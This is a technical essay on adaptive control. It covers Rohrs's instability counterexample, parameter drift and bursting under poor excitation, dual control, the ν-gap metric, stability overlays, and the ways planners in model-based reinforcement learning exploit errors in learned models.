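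The command's constant part, 0.3, causes the other gain to change too. As *k_r* rises, the average output starts to exceed 0.3, and the update law strengthens the feedback to bring it down. Stronger feedback makes the loop respond more to waves at 16.1 radians per second, which speeds up the whole process.

Rohrs and colleagues report that the wave in the output and the gains grow steadily until the loop through the update law amplifies the wave by a factor of more than one, after which everything grows very quickly. This happened while the gains were still well inside the region where a frozen controller would be stable. The scale of their plot for *k_y* ends at −12, short of the limit of 17. Nguyen repeated the run in the NASA paper *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* and found the same instability within 20 seconds.

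In the run at 8 radians per second, the loop delays the wave by 133 degrees at the starting gains, which is already more than the proofs allow. But stronger feedback shortens the lag at this frequency. By the cubic above, the lag falls to 90 degrees when |*k_y*| reaches 3.8 and keeps falling as |*k_y*| grows, so the adaptation moves the loop toward a region where the update law adjusts the gains in the right direction. At 16.1 radians per second the lag stays at 180 degrees for every stable gain, so no stable gain brings the loop into such a region.

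The first failure was fast mostly because *k_r* was adapting. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, used the same plant and command but fixed *k_r* at 1.5 and let only *k_y* adapt. The feedback gain took 1,377 seconds to drift to about −15, where a limit in their update law began to hold it. Without the limit, this loop also went unstable.

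In the thesis, Rohrs tried filtering out the fast waves before they reached the update law. Filtering the plant's output did not help, and filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which a wave could destabilize the loop, because the filter adds its own lag.

### Drift under a disturbance at any frequency

A designer can keep high-frequency signals out of the command, but disturbances are harder to exclude, and they can destabilize the control loop even without a phase reversal.

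Suppose the command is a constant *R* and the disturbance is a wave. Let *W* be the amplitude of the wave that remains in the measured output after feedback has acted on it. The reference model's output contains no wave, so the error contains exactly the same wave as the output does. Multiplying them gives a square, which is never negative and averages *W*²/2 whatever the frequency. If *ē* is the average error, the average rates of change are

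d|*k_y*|/d*t* = *Rē* + *W*²/2,  d*k_r*/d*t* = −*Rē*.

The average output stays at the command only if *k_r* equals |*k_y*| + ½, so the two gains have to rise together. Setting the rates equal gives

d|*k_y*|/d*t* = *W*²/4.

The feedback gain therefore rises slowly for as long as the disturbance lasts. The average error is −*W*²/4*R*, which stays below a tenth in magnitude in the run with the disturbance 0.5 sin 8*t*. The gains move along a line of settings that all keep the average output close to the command.

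We can check this formula against the plots. With the disturbance 0.5 sin 8*t*, the wave *W* starts at 0.55, rises to about 0.75 and falls to about 0.19 as the feedback gets stronger. Adding up the drift gives about 590 seconds for |*k_y*| to reach 17. The published plot covers 560 seconds and shows only the onset of the instability, with a gain scale that runs to −30. The agreement is good for an estimate that ignores the ripples in the gains.

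With the disturbance at 16.1 radians per second, feedback amplifies the wave throughout the drift. By the time |*k_y*| reaches 8.5, the wave has doubled in size and the drift is four times as fast. The same calculation gives 81 seconds, compared with 72 in the plot.

For a constant disturbance of 3 and a command of zero, the error and the output are both 3/(1 + 2|*k_y*|). The gain grows at a rate equal to the square of the error and takes about 800 seconds to reach 17. Its growth keeps slowing because stronger feedback suppresses a constant disturbance better. After the gain passes the limit, the oscillation still has to build up from almost nothing, which would account for much of the remaining time on the 1,120-second plot. The run is troubling because holding an output at zero against a constant disturbance is about the simplest task for a controller.

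Rohrs and colleagues also tried a plant whose extra factor was 100/(*s*² + 8*s* + 100), which is slower and much more prone to oscillate. With the same first-order part, the limit on |*k_y*| falls from 17 to about 4.4. A disturbance of 0.1 sin 8*t*, a fifth of the earlier size, destabilized the loop about as quickly.

The threshold of 17 also assumes that the gains stand still. In the thesis, Rohrs found that a larger constant command speeds up the adaptation loop, much as doubling the command did under the MIT rule, and that in the presence of unmodeled dynamics this can cause instability without any disturbance. If *C* stands for the last term of the cubic, the equation for small motions around a constant command *R*, with both gains adapting, is

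*s*⁴ + 31*s*³ + 259*s*² + *Cs* + 916*R*² = 0.

At the starting gains, this is stable for commands up to about 2.1, so the command of 2 in the disturbance runs is just inside the limit. For commands above about 4.3, no feedback gain makes it stable. The size of the command does not affect the stability of a frozen linear controller.

### How small a disturbance matters

Rohrs and his coauthors stressed that the drift ends in instability however small the disturbance is, and that the disturbance's size affects only how long this takes. This is correct under a constant command, but the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long.

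In the 1982 conference version, a far smaller disturbance, of 5.59 millionths at 16.1 radians per second, appeared to destabilize the loop. By the drift formula, that would take some 20,000 years. In their 1983 report, Rohrs and colleagues corrected errors in the original simulations and credited Bernie Cyr and the control theorist Petar Kokotovic with finding them. The disturbances in the corrected runs are between about 60,000 and a million times larger. The qualitative result still held, but the corrected runs no longer suggested that an immeasurably small disturbance would soon destabilize a real controller.

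An engineer would worry about cases between these extremes. Rohrs and his coauthors give the example of the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity, a disturbance that every plant is exposed to. Feedback hardly affects a wave that fast, so a hum of amplitude 0.01 moves |*k_y*| by 0.000025 per second. Under a constant command, the loop would reach its limit in about a week, long after a typical acceptance test had ended but well within the life of a chemical plant.

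Even a disturbance that fades to zero can make the feedback gain grow without bound. Nguyen constructs an example with a first-order plant, in which the disturbance and the plant's output both slowly fade to zero while the gain reaches nearly −190 after 5,000 simulated seconds. That plant stays stable however large the gain becomes, but one with unmodeled fast poles would not.

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) called the instability of slow adaptation a new phenomenon that feedback systems with fixed parameters do not show. The usual checks on a controller are poorly suited to finding it, because an engineer who froze the gains at any moment before they reached the limit would measure a stable loop, and the margin would look ample for most of the run.

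### What the counterexample proved

The authors softened their conclusion over three years. In 1982 they wrote that none of the algorithms they considered could be used with confidence in a practical design, because instability would set in "with a high probability". In their 1983 report they still denied that the algorithms were serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. By 1985 they had limited the claim to the algorithms "as they are presented in the literature", and they accepted their use where a known stable backup controller, or some other "safety net", could guarantee stability. They also called for research into how the adaptive systems already in use differed from the theoretical ones.

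In a commentary printed directly after Rohrs and colleagues' paper, the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but thought that the infinite-gain argument explained only part of the problem. He argued that a constant command supplies enough information to determine only one parameter, while this controller adjusts two. The gains can therefore end up anywhere on a curve, which in the example is the line *k_r* = |*k_y*| + ½. Disturbances push them along it until the feedback is too strong for the dynamics that the model leaves out.

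A sinusoidal command determines both gains, and Åström's analysis found that the frequency decides where they come to rest and whether they stay there. The cubic makes this concrete. For a pure wave of frequency *ω*, the real plant's response matches the reference model's exactly when

*k_r* = 3(259 − *ω*²)/458 and |*k_y*| = *k_r* − ½ + 31*ω*²/458.

Perfect adaptation brings the controller closer to instability as the command gets faster. At 2 radians per second, the matching feedback gain is −1.4, close to the designer's ideal. At 8 it is −5.1, still well within the stability limit. At 16.1 it reaches that limit, −17, and the matching *k_r* is zero.

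Åström's account explains more than the infinite-gain argument does. The infinite-gain component is present in every run, including the one at 8 radians per second where nothing went wrong, so a designer cannot use it alone to predict which runs will fail. His remedy was a command containing a slow wave large enough to outweigh the noise. Where the designer cannot choose the command, he suggested monitoring how informative the signals are, and either adding a perturbation or switching the adaptation off when they are not informative enough. He summed this up as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

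Rohrs and colleagues had a good answer to part of this. The command that made the first run fail satisfies the usual formal test for sufficient excitation, so passing the test does not make a command safe. The excitation has to be at low frequencies and strong enough to outweigh the destabilizing effects. They described such excitation as one side of "a delicate engineering tradeoff" and warned that the modeling error it allows for may be extremely small. The two sides soon collaborated on *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

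Anderson's 2005 review objected to the broader conclusion on other grounds. One was that the positive-real premise is sufficient for stability, but nobody had shown that it was necessary, so the same algorithm may still control a plant that violates it. This is right, and Rohrs's own run at 8 radians per second is an example, since the lag started at 133 degrees and no instability followed. But the objection does not apply to the runs that did fail, and Rohrs and his colleagues gave a mechanism for those failures as well as simulating them.

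Anderson also pointed out that the results covered only particular algorithms and that others were possible. Rohrs had already argued in his thesis that any kind of adaptation involves infinite gain, but the critics' argument is stronger here. An update law can stop its integrator from running indefinitely and still learn. Hussain and colleagues proved that limiting the feedback gain to 16.7 keeps every signal bounded on Rohrs's own plant for any bounded command. Their proof does require a description of the unmodeled dynamics good enough to show that 16.7 is a safe limit.

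The remaining objection was that adaptive controllers were already working in practice. Their success rules out the strongest reading of the 1982 paper, that instability was close to inevitable, but it is a weaker defence of the theorems. According to Åström, several practical systems already used variations of the measures he recommended, such as switching off adaptation when the signals carried too little information. The 1980 stability proofs include no such measures, so those systems' good record is evidence for the engineers' additions at least as much as for the algorithms in the proofs.

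## Persistent excitation: when the data stop correcting the model

Control theorists have an exact condition for when signals carry enough information to correct a model. A plant with two unknown constants, *b* and *c*, is enough to explain it:

d*y*/d*t* = *bu* − *cy*.

An estimator predicts the rate of change of *y* by multiplying its estimate of *b* by the measured signal *u* and its estimate of *c* by −*y*, then adding the products. Let the vector *w*, called the regressor, contain the signals *u* and −*y*, and let *φ* contain the errors in the estimates. If nothing else acts on the plant, the residual (the difference between prediction and observation) equals *w*·*φ*. The residual is therefore zero whenever *φ* is perpendicular to *w*, however large the errors in the estimates are.

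The signals are persistently exciting if there is some window length *T* and some positive number *δ* such that, for every starting time *t* and every vector *v* of length one,

∫ (*w*·*v*)² d*τ* ≥ *δ*, integrating from *t* to *t* + *T*.

The condition requires an estimation error in any direction to produce a residual of some minimum total size within every *T*-second window, so a day of active testing followed by a month with little activity does not satisfy it.

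A gradient estimator with adaptation gain *g* reduces the squared length of the error *φ* at the rate 2*g*(*w*·*φ*)². If *g* is small, persistent excitation makes the error shrink by at least a fixed fraction in each window. A small disturbance can then move the estimates only until the decay balances its effect. Without excitation, at least one direction has no decay, and the effects of disturbances in that direction add up.

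A sinusoidal command gives two numbers, the plant's gain and phase lag at that frequency, while a constant command gives only a gain. A linear plant whose transfer function has *m* unknown coefficients in the numerator and *n* in the denominator therefore needs a command with *m* + *n* distinct frequencies, counting a constant as one and a sinusoid as two. The plant above has two unknowns, so a single sinusoid is enough and a constant is not. This rule assumes that the plant belongs to the model class, and it does not specify how strong the sinusoids must be.

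### A burst, from drift to recovery

Anderson's 2005 review uses this plant to explain bursting, a sudden instability after a long quiet period. Suppose that *b* and *c* are both 1 and the command is constant. Once the loop settles, *u* and *y* are constant and equal, so the data determine only the ratio *b*/*c*. Any pair of equal estimates fits the data perfectly, whether both are 1, 0.5 or −0.1.

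The controller computes its feedback gain *k* from the estimates, for a target pole of −2. If both estimates equal *p*, the gain is 2/*p* − 1 and the real loop's pole is at −2/*p*.

| Both estimates | Feedback gain *k* | Pole the design predicts | Real pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −2 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 19 | −2 | −20 |
| −0.1 | −21 | −2 | +20 |

Measurement noise slowly moves the estimates along this line, much as disturbances moved the gains in Rohrs's example. As long as *p* is positive, the output stays at the command, so an operator sees nothing wrong. But when the estimates reach −0.1, any small deviation grows about sevenfold every tenth of a second. A real plant with unmodeled fast dynamics could fail while *p* was still positive, because the gain would already be very large.

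The instability then provides the missing information. With a gain of −21, a deviation grows at the rate 21*b* − *c*, and the data show that this rate is 20. Data from the quiet period had already shown that *b* equals *c*, so both must be 1. The estimates return to their true values, the gain returns to 1 and the deviation dies away. Once the signals are constant again, the drift resumes.

Engineers saw such bursts in working adaptive systems during the 1970s and 1980s. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) traced them to poor excitation. Bursts also occurred in telephone echo cancellers, which learn how a circuit reflects a speaker's voice and subtract the predicted echo. *Bursting in adaptive hybrids* (Sethares, Johnson and Rohrs, 1989) describes long periods of successful cancellation on shorter circuits, interrupted by brief periods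 of wildly oscillating signals.

Estimators that discount old data can burst for a related reason. This discounting, called forgetting, lets the estimates follow a changing plant. In a common version, each new sample reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%. The estimator also keeps a matrix of uncertainty about the parameters, which determines how far the next measurement can move the estimates. Informative data reduce this uncertainty, and forgetting increases it. In a direction with no excitation, only forgetting operates, so the uncertainty grows about 23,000-fold in 1,000 samples. When the command then changes, the estimates can jump sharply. Wittenmark (1986), in *On the Role of Filters in Adaptive Control*, calls this estimator windup and warns that it can cause a burst in the plant's output.

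### Why a better estimator does not solve the problem

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, argued that bursting comes from the objective that estimators minimize, whatever their form. His proof covers any estimator that uses only past data, changes its estimates at a finite rate, and converges to the true parameters when the model is exact and the signals are persistently exciting.

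The proof starts from any wrong set of parameters. The signals are persistently exciting but so weak that the wrong parameters and the true ones predict almost the same output, and the disturbance equals the tiny difference between the two predictions. The measurements are then exactly those of an undisturbed plant with the wrong parameters, so an estimator that works correctly on undisturbed plants converges to the wrong parameters. If the signals later become strong in the direction of the parameter error, the residual jumps.

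For example, suppose the wrong parameters differ from the true ones by 10. With signals of size 0.001, a disturbance of 0.01 is enough to hide the error. When the signals rise to 1, the prediction is off by about 10. A disturbance one-tenth as large could hide the same error if the signals were also one-tenth as large, so shrinking the disturbance does not improve the worst case. The worst case depends on the strength of the later signals and on the range of parameters the designer considers possible.

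This is a worst case, and outside noise would rarely match the signals so closely. But unmodeled dynamics respond to the same input as the modeled part of the plant, so the errors they cause are naturally related to the signals. Tsakalis also shows that a burst can occur without a disturbance if the plant itself changes. While the regressor is zero, the true parameters can move any distance without producing a residual. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to this movement, and the error appears only when the signals return.

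The weak signals in the proof satisfy the formal definition of persistent excitation, because *δ* can be any positive number.

### Excitation at the right frequencies

Strong excitation does not help if it is at the wrong frequencies, as Rohrs's first run showed. Suppose an actuator with a time constant of 0.05 seconds drives the plant with *b* = *c* = 1, and the model omits the actuator. A single sinusoid still satisfies the counting rule. For each frequency *ω*, exactly one pair of estimates reproduces the real gain and phase lag:

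*b̂* ≈ 0.95 and *ĉ* ≈ 0.95(1 − 0.05*ω*²).

At 1 radian per second, *ĉ* is 0.90, which is close to the true value. At 4.5 it is about zero, and at 10 it is −3.8, which makes the model strongly unstable even though the plant is stable. The fit is perfect in each case, so the residual does not reveal the error.

Wittenmark reports a general version of this result. When the input contains only as many frequencies as the model has parameters, counted as above, the fitted model matches the plant exactly at those frequencies but is not guaranteed to match it elsewhere. A controller needs an accurate model mainly around the crossover frequency, where the loop's amplification falls to one, so excitation that is too fast makes the model accurate in the wrong frequency range.

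Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic used the term "dominantly rich" for the strong, low-frequency excitation that Rohrs and colleagues called for. But to decide which frequencies are safe, a designer needs some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out.

Excitation also disturbs the plant, so a stronger signal improves the estimates but makes the control worse. If the loop has its pole at −2, a sine wave at 2 radians per second added to the command appears in the output at 71% of its amplitude. To identify a heating process this way, the operator has to keep changing the temperature that the controller is supposed to hold steady.

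### Stopping, probing and estimating less

A dead zone is one way to follow Åström's rule about bad data. It turns the estimator off whenever the residual is small. This stops noise from moving the estimates, but the residual can be small either because the model is right or because the signals are uninformative. In Anderson's example, the residual is zero whenever the two estimates are equal, whatever their value.

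Åström suggested monitoring the excitation itself, which avoids this ambiguity. The controller can compute the integral in the definition over the latest window and find the direction *v* in which it is smallest. The calculation uses only measured signals, so it works even when the estimates are wrong. If the smallest value falls too low, the controller stops adapting or adds a perturbation. This protects against drift caused by poor data, but the fast sinusoid in the actuator example would pass the check.

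Wittenmark describes a method by Tore Hägglund in which the estimator forgets old data only in directions where new information arrives. Wittenmark simulated a loop whose command was a square wave for 300 time units and then constant. With ordinary forgetting, the uncertainty began to climb after the command stopped changing, but with Hägglund's method it levelled off.

Frozen estimates cannot follow a plant that changes, so the controller eventually has to start learning again. Ydstie's *Critical Review of 30 years of Adaptive Control* (2010) recommends turning estimation off when the signals are not excited, adapting fast during transients, and exciting the plant when necessary at steady state, though he writes that "How to excite is an unresolved question." One of his slides shows good and poor control alternating. He criticizes the idea that slow adaptation would solve the problem, because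 slow adaptation depends on persistent excitation.

For simple controllers, a relay auto-tuner is a good practical solution. Åström's 1985 paper *Adaptive Control* describes one that briefly replaces the controller with a relay, a switch that applies a fixed positive or negative input depending on the sign of the error. The loop then oscillates at roughly the frequency where the plant's phase lag is 180 degrees, which is where a designer most needs to know the gain. If the relay's output is ±*d* and the plant's output swings by ±*a*, the plant's gain at that frequency is about π*a*/(4*d*).

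On the three-stage plant from the thermostat discussion, a relay of ±1 would produce swings of about ±0.16 with a period of 3.6 seconds. The formula then gives a gain of one eighth, which correctly implies that the loop becomes unstable at an amplification of 8. The tuner would use this result to set the controller and then stop adapting. The method works without a model of the plant's order, and the operator can limit the size of the swings. However, the controller cannot respond to later changes until someone orders another test.

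Another remedy is to estimate fewer parameters. If an engineer already knows *c*, a constant command is enough to determine *b*. Vernade and colleagues did something similar with a simulated running robot called the Half-Cheetah. They trained it to run with reinforcement learning, then halved the damping in its six joints, which sharply reduced its performance. An adaptive controller restored the joints' earlier behaviour, and the robot could run again. Since only the damping had changed, the controller adjusted just one gain per joint. They used a very small adaptation gain and limited how far a feedback setting could move, and they note that the guarantees for linear plants no longer hold after their changes to the algorithm.

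Even a single parameter can burst if the model omits something. In slides by Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, the plant is

*y*(*t* + 1) = *θy*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *a*,

where the model omits the constant offset *a*. The controller applies *u* = −*θ̂y* + *y₀* to bring the output to *y₀*. The output does settle at *y₀*, but the estimate settles at *θ* + *a*/*y₀*, because it absorbs the offset. With the estimate held there, each step multiplies a deviation by −*a*/*y₀*. If the offset is nearly as large as the command, deviations hardly shrink, and the continuing adaptation is enough to make the loop unstable. For the settings in one of Åström's examples, this happens once *a* exceeds about 95% of *y₀*.

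The output then swings around its target. The swings raise the average of *y*² but not the average of *y*. This difference lets the estimator separate the offset from *θ*, which pulls the estimate back. The output settles, and the estimate starts to climb again. Åström's plots show this cycle repeating over 2,000 steps. A constant command satisfies the counting rule for one parameter, so the cause here is the missing offset.

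Åström also shows that noise in the parameters can cause bursts without any slow drift. Adaptation feeds sensor noise into the controller's parameters, so he studied a simple stable system whose coefficient fluctuates randomly. Its output stays near zero most of the time but occasionally becomes large. If the fluctuations are strong enough, the variance of the output is infinite. An engineer who measured the average squared error during a quiet stretch could badly underestimate the risk.

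### Dual control

Feldbaum's dual control treats the choice between probing and regulating as an optimization problem. The controller minimizes the expected total future loss, accounting for both random noise and its uncertainty about the plant. Each input moves the plant and also changes the probability distribution over the unknown parameters. The optimal input balances the immediate loss against the value of the information gained from the next measurement.

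*Adaptive Control* uses an integrator whose gain has an unknown sign, a plant that no controller with constant gain can handle. In a simple noise-free version, the output follows

*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *bu*(*t*),

where *b* is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose that *y* is 1, the target is zero and the cost at each step is the square of the next output. For an input *u*, the expected cost of the next step is 1 + *u*². A controller that considers only that step chooses *u* = 0. It learns nothing, so it faces the same choice again and pays a cost of 1 at every step forever.

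A controller that plans two steps ahead does much better. With an input of 0.1, the output becomes either 1.1 or 0.9, which reveals the sign of *b*. The next input can then remove the deviation, for an expected total cost of 1.01. With measurement noise, such a small input might not reveal the sign, and the controller would have to balance the information gained from a larger input against the disturbance it causes.

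Engineers can rarely compute the exact solution for a realistic plant. Even with one state, two unknown parameters and Gaussian uncertainty, the calculation must track six numbers: the state, the two parameter estimates and three numbers that describe the uncertainty in those estimates. With 100 possible values for each, there are a trillion combinations. Vernade and colleagues point out that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Practical controllers therefore use the rules of thumb above, or approximations.

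Dual control also assumes that the model class is right. In the example, the probe reveals the sign only because the theory allows just two plants. If an unmodeled delay left the output at 1 for another step, neither value of *b* would fit the measurement, and the theory would not specify what to do next.

### Exploration in current research

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the excitation condition. According to Vernade and colleagues, the classical convergence proofs for simple learning algorithms require the system to try every action in every state infinitely often. Systems commonly ensure this by choosing a random action some of the time, which they describe as a form of persistent excitation. This works in the long run but can waste a lot of data.

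More efficient algorithms aim to minimize regret, the total shortfall in performance compared with the best possible policy. Many are optimistic, meaning that they act as if the most favourable plant consistent with the data were the real one. In the integrator example, an optimistic controller might assume *b* = 1 and apply *u* = −1, which would change the output to either 0 or 2. Either result would reveal the sign of *b*, so the regret is small, but half the time the deviation doubles before the controller can correct it. Because regret is summed over time, a good bound on it can still allow a brief, dangerous excursion.

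Systems that use large neural networks mostly explore using heuristics such as added noise. Vernade and colleagues found little if any work connecting these heuristics to the principles behind the theory. One open problem they list is how to design exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning at the same time.

Chen, Ghai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, prove that deliberate exploration can keep a plant's states bounded relative to the outside disturbance even when the model is somewhat wrong. They approximate a nonlinear plant by a linear one with *d* states and allow any modeling error whose total size is at most a fraction *h* of the total size of the states so far. Their algorithm applies a large input in each direction in turn, estimates the linear part from the responses and then controls the plant. If *h* is at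 most 1/(12√*d*), or about 4% for four states, the size of the states stays within a finite multiple of that of the disturbance.

This is a stronger kind of result than the 1980 theorems because it covers modeling error and bounds the size of the transient. But the bound is enormous and grows exponentially with the number of states, and an earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth. The probes are huge because each has to outweigh whatever the unknown plant is already doing. For two states and a bound of 2 on the plant's coefficient matrices, with the most favourable values of the other constants, the formulas make the second probe about 37,000 times as large as the assumed disturbance, and the last hundreds of billions of times as large. An engineer would hope to use much smaller probes, but the proof would not cover them. The result also requires as many independent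 inputs as states, which most machines don't have.

Much of adaptive control avoids these probes by giving up accurate estimates and tracking without persistent excitation. Vernade and colleagues cite recent work by Iasson Karafyllis and Miroslav Krstic that makes the regulation error arbitrarily small despite disturbances and large uncertainty about the parameters. Tsakalis notes that earlier robust designs, which also keep all signals bounded without excitation, typically limit only an average of the error. Short bursts of large error can therefore recur indefinitely without violating the guarantee.

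Wrong estimates become a problem when someone reuses them. In Anderson's example, a controller with both estimates at 0.1 holds the output exactly at a constant command. If an engineer used the same estimates to design a new controller with a pole at −5, the real pole would be at −50.

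## Why a model accurate under one controller can fail under another

Engineers often fit a model to data recorded from a plant under its present controller, then use the model to design a better controller and install it on the plant. If the new controller performs worse than they hoped, they record new data and repeat the cycle. Control theorists call this iterative identification and redesign. An adaptive controller runs the same cycle automatically, often at every sampling instant.

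A good fit to data recorded under one controller is evidence that the model is accurate only under that controller, because the data contain only the frequencies and signal sizes that the controller produced. A faster controller can make stability depend on frequencies that the data barely cover. For example, a two-stage model of a three-stage plant can fit data from a slow controller well and still wrongly predict that the plant would be stable under a faster one. Testing the model on new data from the old controller doesn't reveal the problem, because the new data have the same gaps.

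### A lag that shows only at high gain

Anderson's 2005 review illustrates the problem with two plants:

*P₁* = 1/(*s* + 1) and *P₂* = 1/((*s* + 1)(0.1*s* + 1)).

*P₂* has an extra lag with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, perhaps from an actuator. After a sudden change of input, both outputs rise to the same level and never differ by more than 8% of that level. Suppose *P₁* is the engineer's model, *P₂* is the real plant, and the controller applies *u* = *k*(*r* − *y*). With *k* = 1, the model predicts a closed-loop pole at −2, while the real loop has poles at −2.3 and −8.7. Both outputs settle smoothly at half the command, which seems to confirm the model.

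An output that reaches only half the command is poor tracking, so the engineer raises *k* to 100. The model now predicts a pole at −101 and a smooth, almost instant rise to 99% of the command. The real system's poles are at −5.5 ± 31.3*i*, so its output overshoots its final level by 58% and oscillates at about five cycles per second before it settles.

Now add another lag to the plant, this time of 0.01 seconds. It changes the open-loop response by less than 0.8% of the final level, which sensor noise could easily hide. The closed-loop poles are then the roots of

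0.001*s*³ + 0.111*s*² + 1.11*s* + 1 + *k*,

and the loop is unstable once *k* exceeds about 122. Both *P₁* and *P₂* are stable at every positive gain, so an engineer who had found the first lag and added it to the model would still see no limit.

Two plants can also behave differently on their own but almost identically under a particular controller. An example on MathWorks' *gapmetric* documentation page compares 1/(*s* − 0.001) with 1/(*s* + 0.001). Without feedback, the first plant's output eventually grows without limit and the second's dies away. Under the feedback *u* = −*y*, their poles are at −0.999 and −1.001, so the two loops behave almost identically.

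### The ν-gap

The control theorist Glenn Vinnicombe devised a measure of distance, the ν-gap (nu-gap), for comparing plants under feedback. At a single frequency, let *p₁* and *p₂* be the two plants' responses, written as complex numbers that combine gain and phase. The distance between them is

|*p₁* − *p₂*| / √((1 + |*p₁*|²)(1 + |*p₂*|²)).

Sala (2022), in *ν-gap metric*, explains the distance between two plants at each frequency as the straight-line distance between two points after projecting the complex plane onto a sphere. The ν-gap is the largest such distance over all frequencies if the plants meet a technical condition on their unstable poles and zeros. Otherwise it is 1, the maximum.

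A loop's stability margin can be put on the same scale. For a controller with response *c*, it is the smallest value over all frequencies of

|1 + *pc*| / √((1 + |*p*|²)(1 + |*c*|²)).

If the plant changes and the controller stays the same, the new margin is at least the old margin minus the ν-gap between the two plants (Vinnicombe's main inequality, given in Sasane, 2011). A controller therefore stabilizes every plant whose ν-gap from the model is smaller than the controller's margin with the model.

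Anderson's two plants are 0.085 apart. With a gain of 1, the model's loop has a margin of 0.71, which exceeds that distance, so the real loop must be stable. With a gain of 100, the margin is 0.01, and the inequality does not guarantee stability. If the real plant has both hidden lags, the distance is 0.094 and the guarantee covers gains only up to about 10.6, less than a tenth of the true limit.

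These numbers also depend on units. If the engineer treats the gain of 100 as part of the plant, the margin is again 0.71, but the distance between *P₁* and *P₂* rises to 0.82. The inequality still gives no guarantee, because the two plants are very different for a fast controller, as the larger distance shows. Designers usually include the intended gain in the plant before they calculate a margin. For margins calculated this way, a common rule of thumb treats a value above about 0.3 as good, meaning that the real loop should behave much as designed.

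### Safer changes and their costs

Computing the ν-gap between a model and the real plant requires knowing the real plant. But the margin formula is symmetric in the plant and controller, so the inequality also holds when only the controller changes. The engineer knows both controllers exactly and can estimate the current margin from tests on the real loop. *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control* (Anderson and Gevers, 1998) proposed using Vinnicombe's ν-gap to limit controller adjustments.

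Suppose that an engineer lets each change use up at most half of the measured margin. On the plant with both hidden lags, the first four changes are:

| Present gain | Margin of the real loop | Largest permitted next gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 2.1 |
| 2.1 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 3.9 | 0.21 | 6.6 |
| 6.6 | 0.11 | 10.6 |

If the measurements are accurate, the gain cannot exceed 122 with this method, whatever the model omits. But reaching a gain of about 10 takes four rounds of testing. Each round must excite the plant at the frequencies where the margin is smallest, here about 7 to 11 radians per second, which disturbs the output. The method also needs a stabilizing controller to start from, and it can get stuck if every route to a better controller passes through worse ones.

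A less formal approach is to widen the loop's bandwidth (the range of frequencies it responds to) gradually and compare prediction with observation after each increase. With *P₂* as the plant, the overshoot is 0.4% at a gain of 3 and 14% at a gain of 10, where the model predicts none. The engineer can then look for the missing lag while its effects are still minor. This takes time, and no theorem establishes how small each increase must be.

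Engineers who know roughly what the plant could be can prepare several models in advance. *Multiple Model Adaptive Control, Part 1* (Anderson, Brinsmead and colleagues, 2000) studies how to choose a finite set of controllers that covers all the plants considered possible, and *Multiple Model Adaptive Control. Part 2* (Hespanha, Liberzon and colleagues) compares rules for switching between them. Typically, every model predicts the output, and a supervisor adds up each model's squared errors and connects the controller paired with the model whose total is smallest. This can find a suitable controller quickly, without moving the parameters through bad settings.

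However, the number of models grows quickly with the number of unknown parameters. Ten values for each of four parameters make 10,000 combinations. The guarantee also requires the plant to be close enough to one of the models. And the supervisor compares models using data from the present controller, so it can still choose a model that fits under that controller but fails under the next. At a gain of 1, a little noise could make *P₁* fit better than *P₂*, and the supervisor would then connect the fast controller the engineer had designed for *P₁*.

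In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Rosa, Shamma and colleagues judge controllers by their results instead. An adaptive algorithm proposes a controller from a finite list, and the overlay lets it run for a trial period. The overlay tracks the size of the plant's inputs and outputs, giving less weight to older values. If this size has not shrunk by a set fraction, after an allowance for disturbances, the overlay removes the controller from the list. When the list is empty, the overlay restores it and makes the trials longer and the allowance larger. Rosa and colleagues proved that for a linear plant with bounded disturbances, every signal stays bounded if at least one controller on the list stabilizes the plant.

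Rosa and colleagues tested the overlay on Rohrs's plant with the disturbance 0.5 sin 8*t*, which had destabilized the original controller. With the overlay, the loop reached a stabilizing controller after two switches. The proof needs no model of the plant, but a bad controller has to run long enough to fail before the overlay replaces it. They acknowledge that on a plant that goes unstable quickly, the swings before the switch could be too large in practice.

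All of these methods assume that the goal is achievable. Anderson and Gevers count this among the methods' fundamental problems, because an engineer who does not know the plant cannot know whether an objective is practical. An algorithm with a fixed target may keep adjusting the controller toward it until the loop fails. One that measures its margin could stop when the margin gets too small and report that the target is out of reach. A stability overlay could do the same when its list runs out, although an empty list may only mean that the trials were too short. The owner then has a slower plant than specified. The report may also be wrong, since a different type of controller might have met the target.

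### Planners that search a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, a planner tries thousands of action sequences on a learned world model and executes the one with the best predicted outcome. This selection favours plans that the model overrates, a problem researchers call model exploitation. Suppose that all the plans are equally good and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of *σ*. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans looks 1.5*σ* better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 looks 3.2*σ* better. If the model has a systematic error, a longer search can find plans that the model overrates even more.

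Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested how further search affects a plan's success by executing a planner's plan after every round of search in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. In one simulated task, called Wall, an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal shown in an image. The planner used the cross-entropy method: it sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and drew the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. The plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The 30-round plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

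Tian and colleagues traced the failures to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model, DINO-WM, learned both rates and predicted half the true change in position for each action. Its error on validation data looked normal, but the planner found plans with oversized actions that succeeded only in the model. Fine-tuning on corrected positions cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%.

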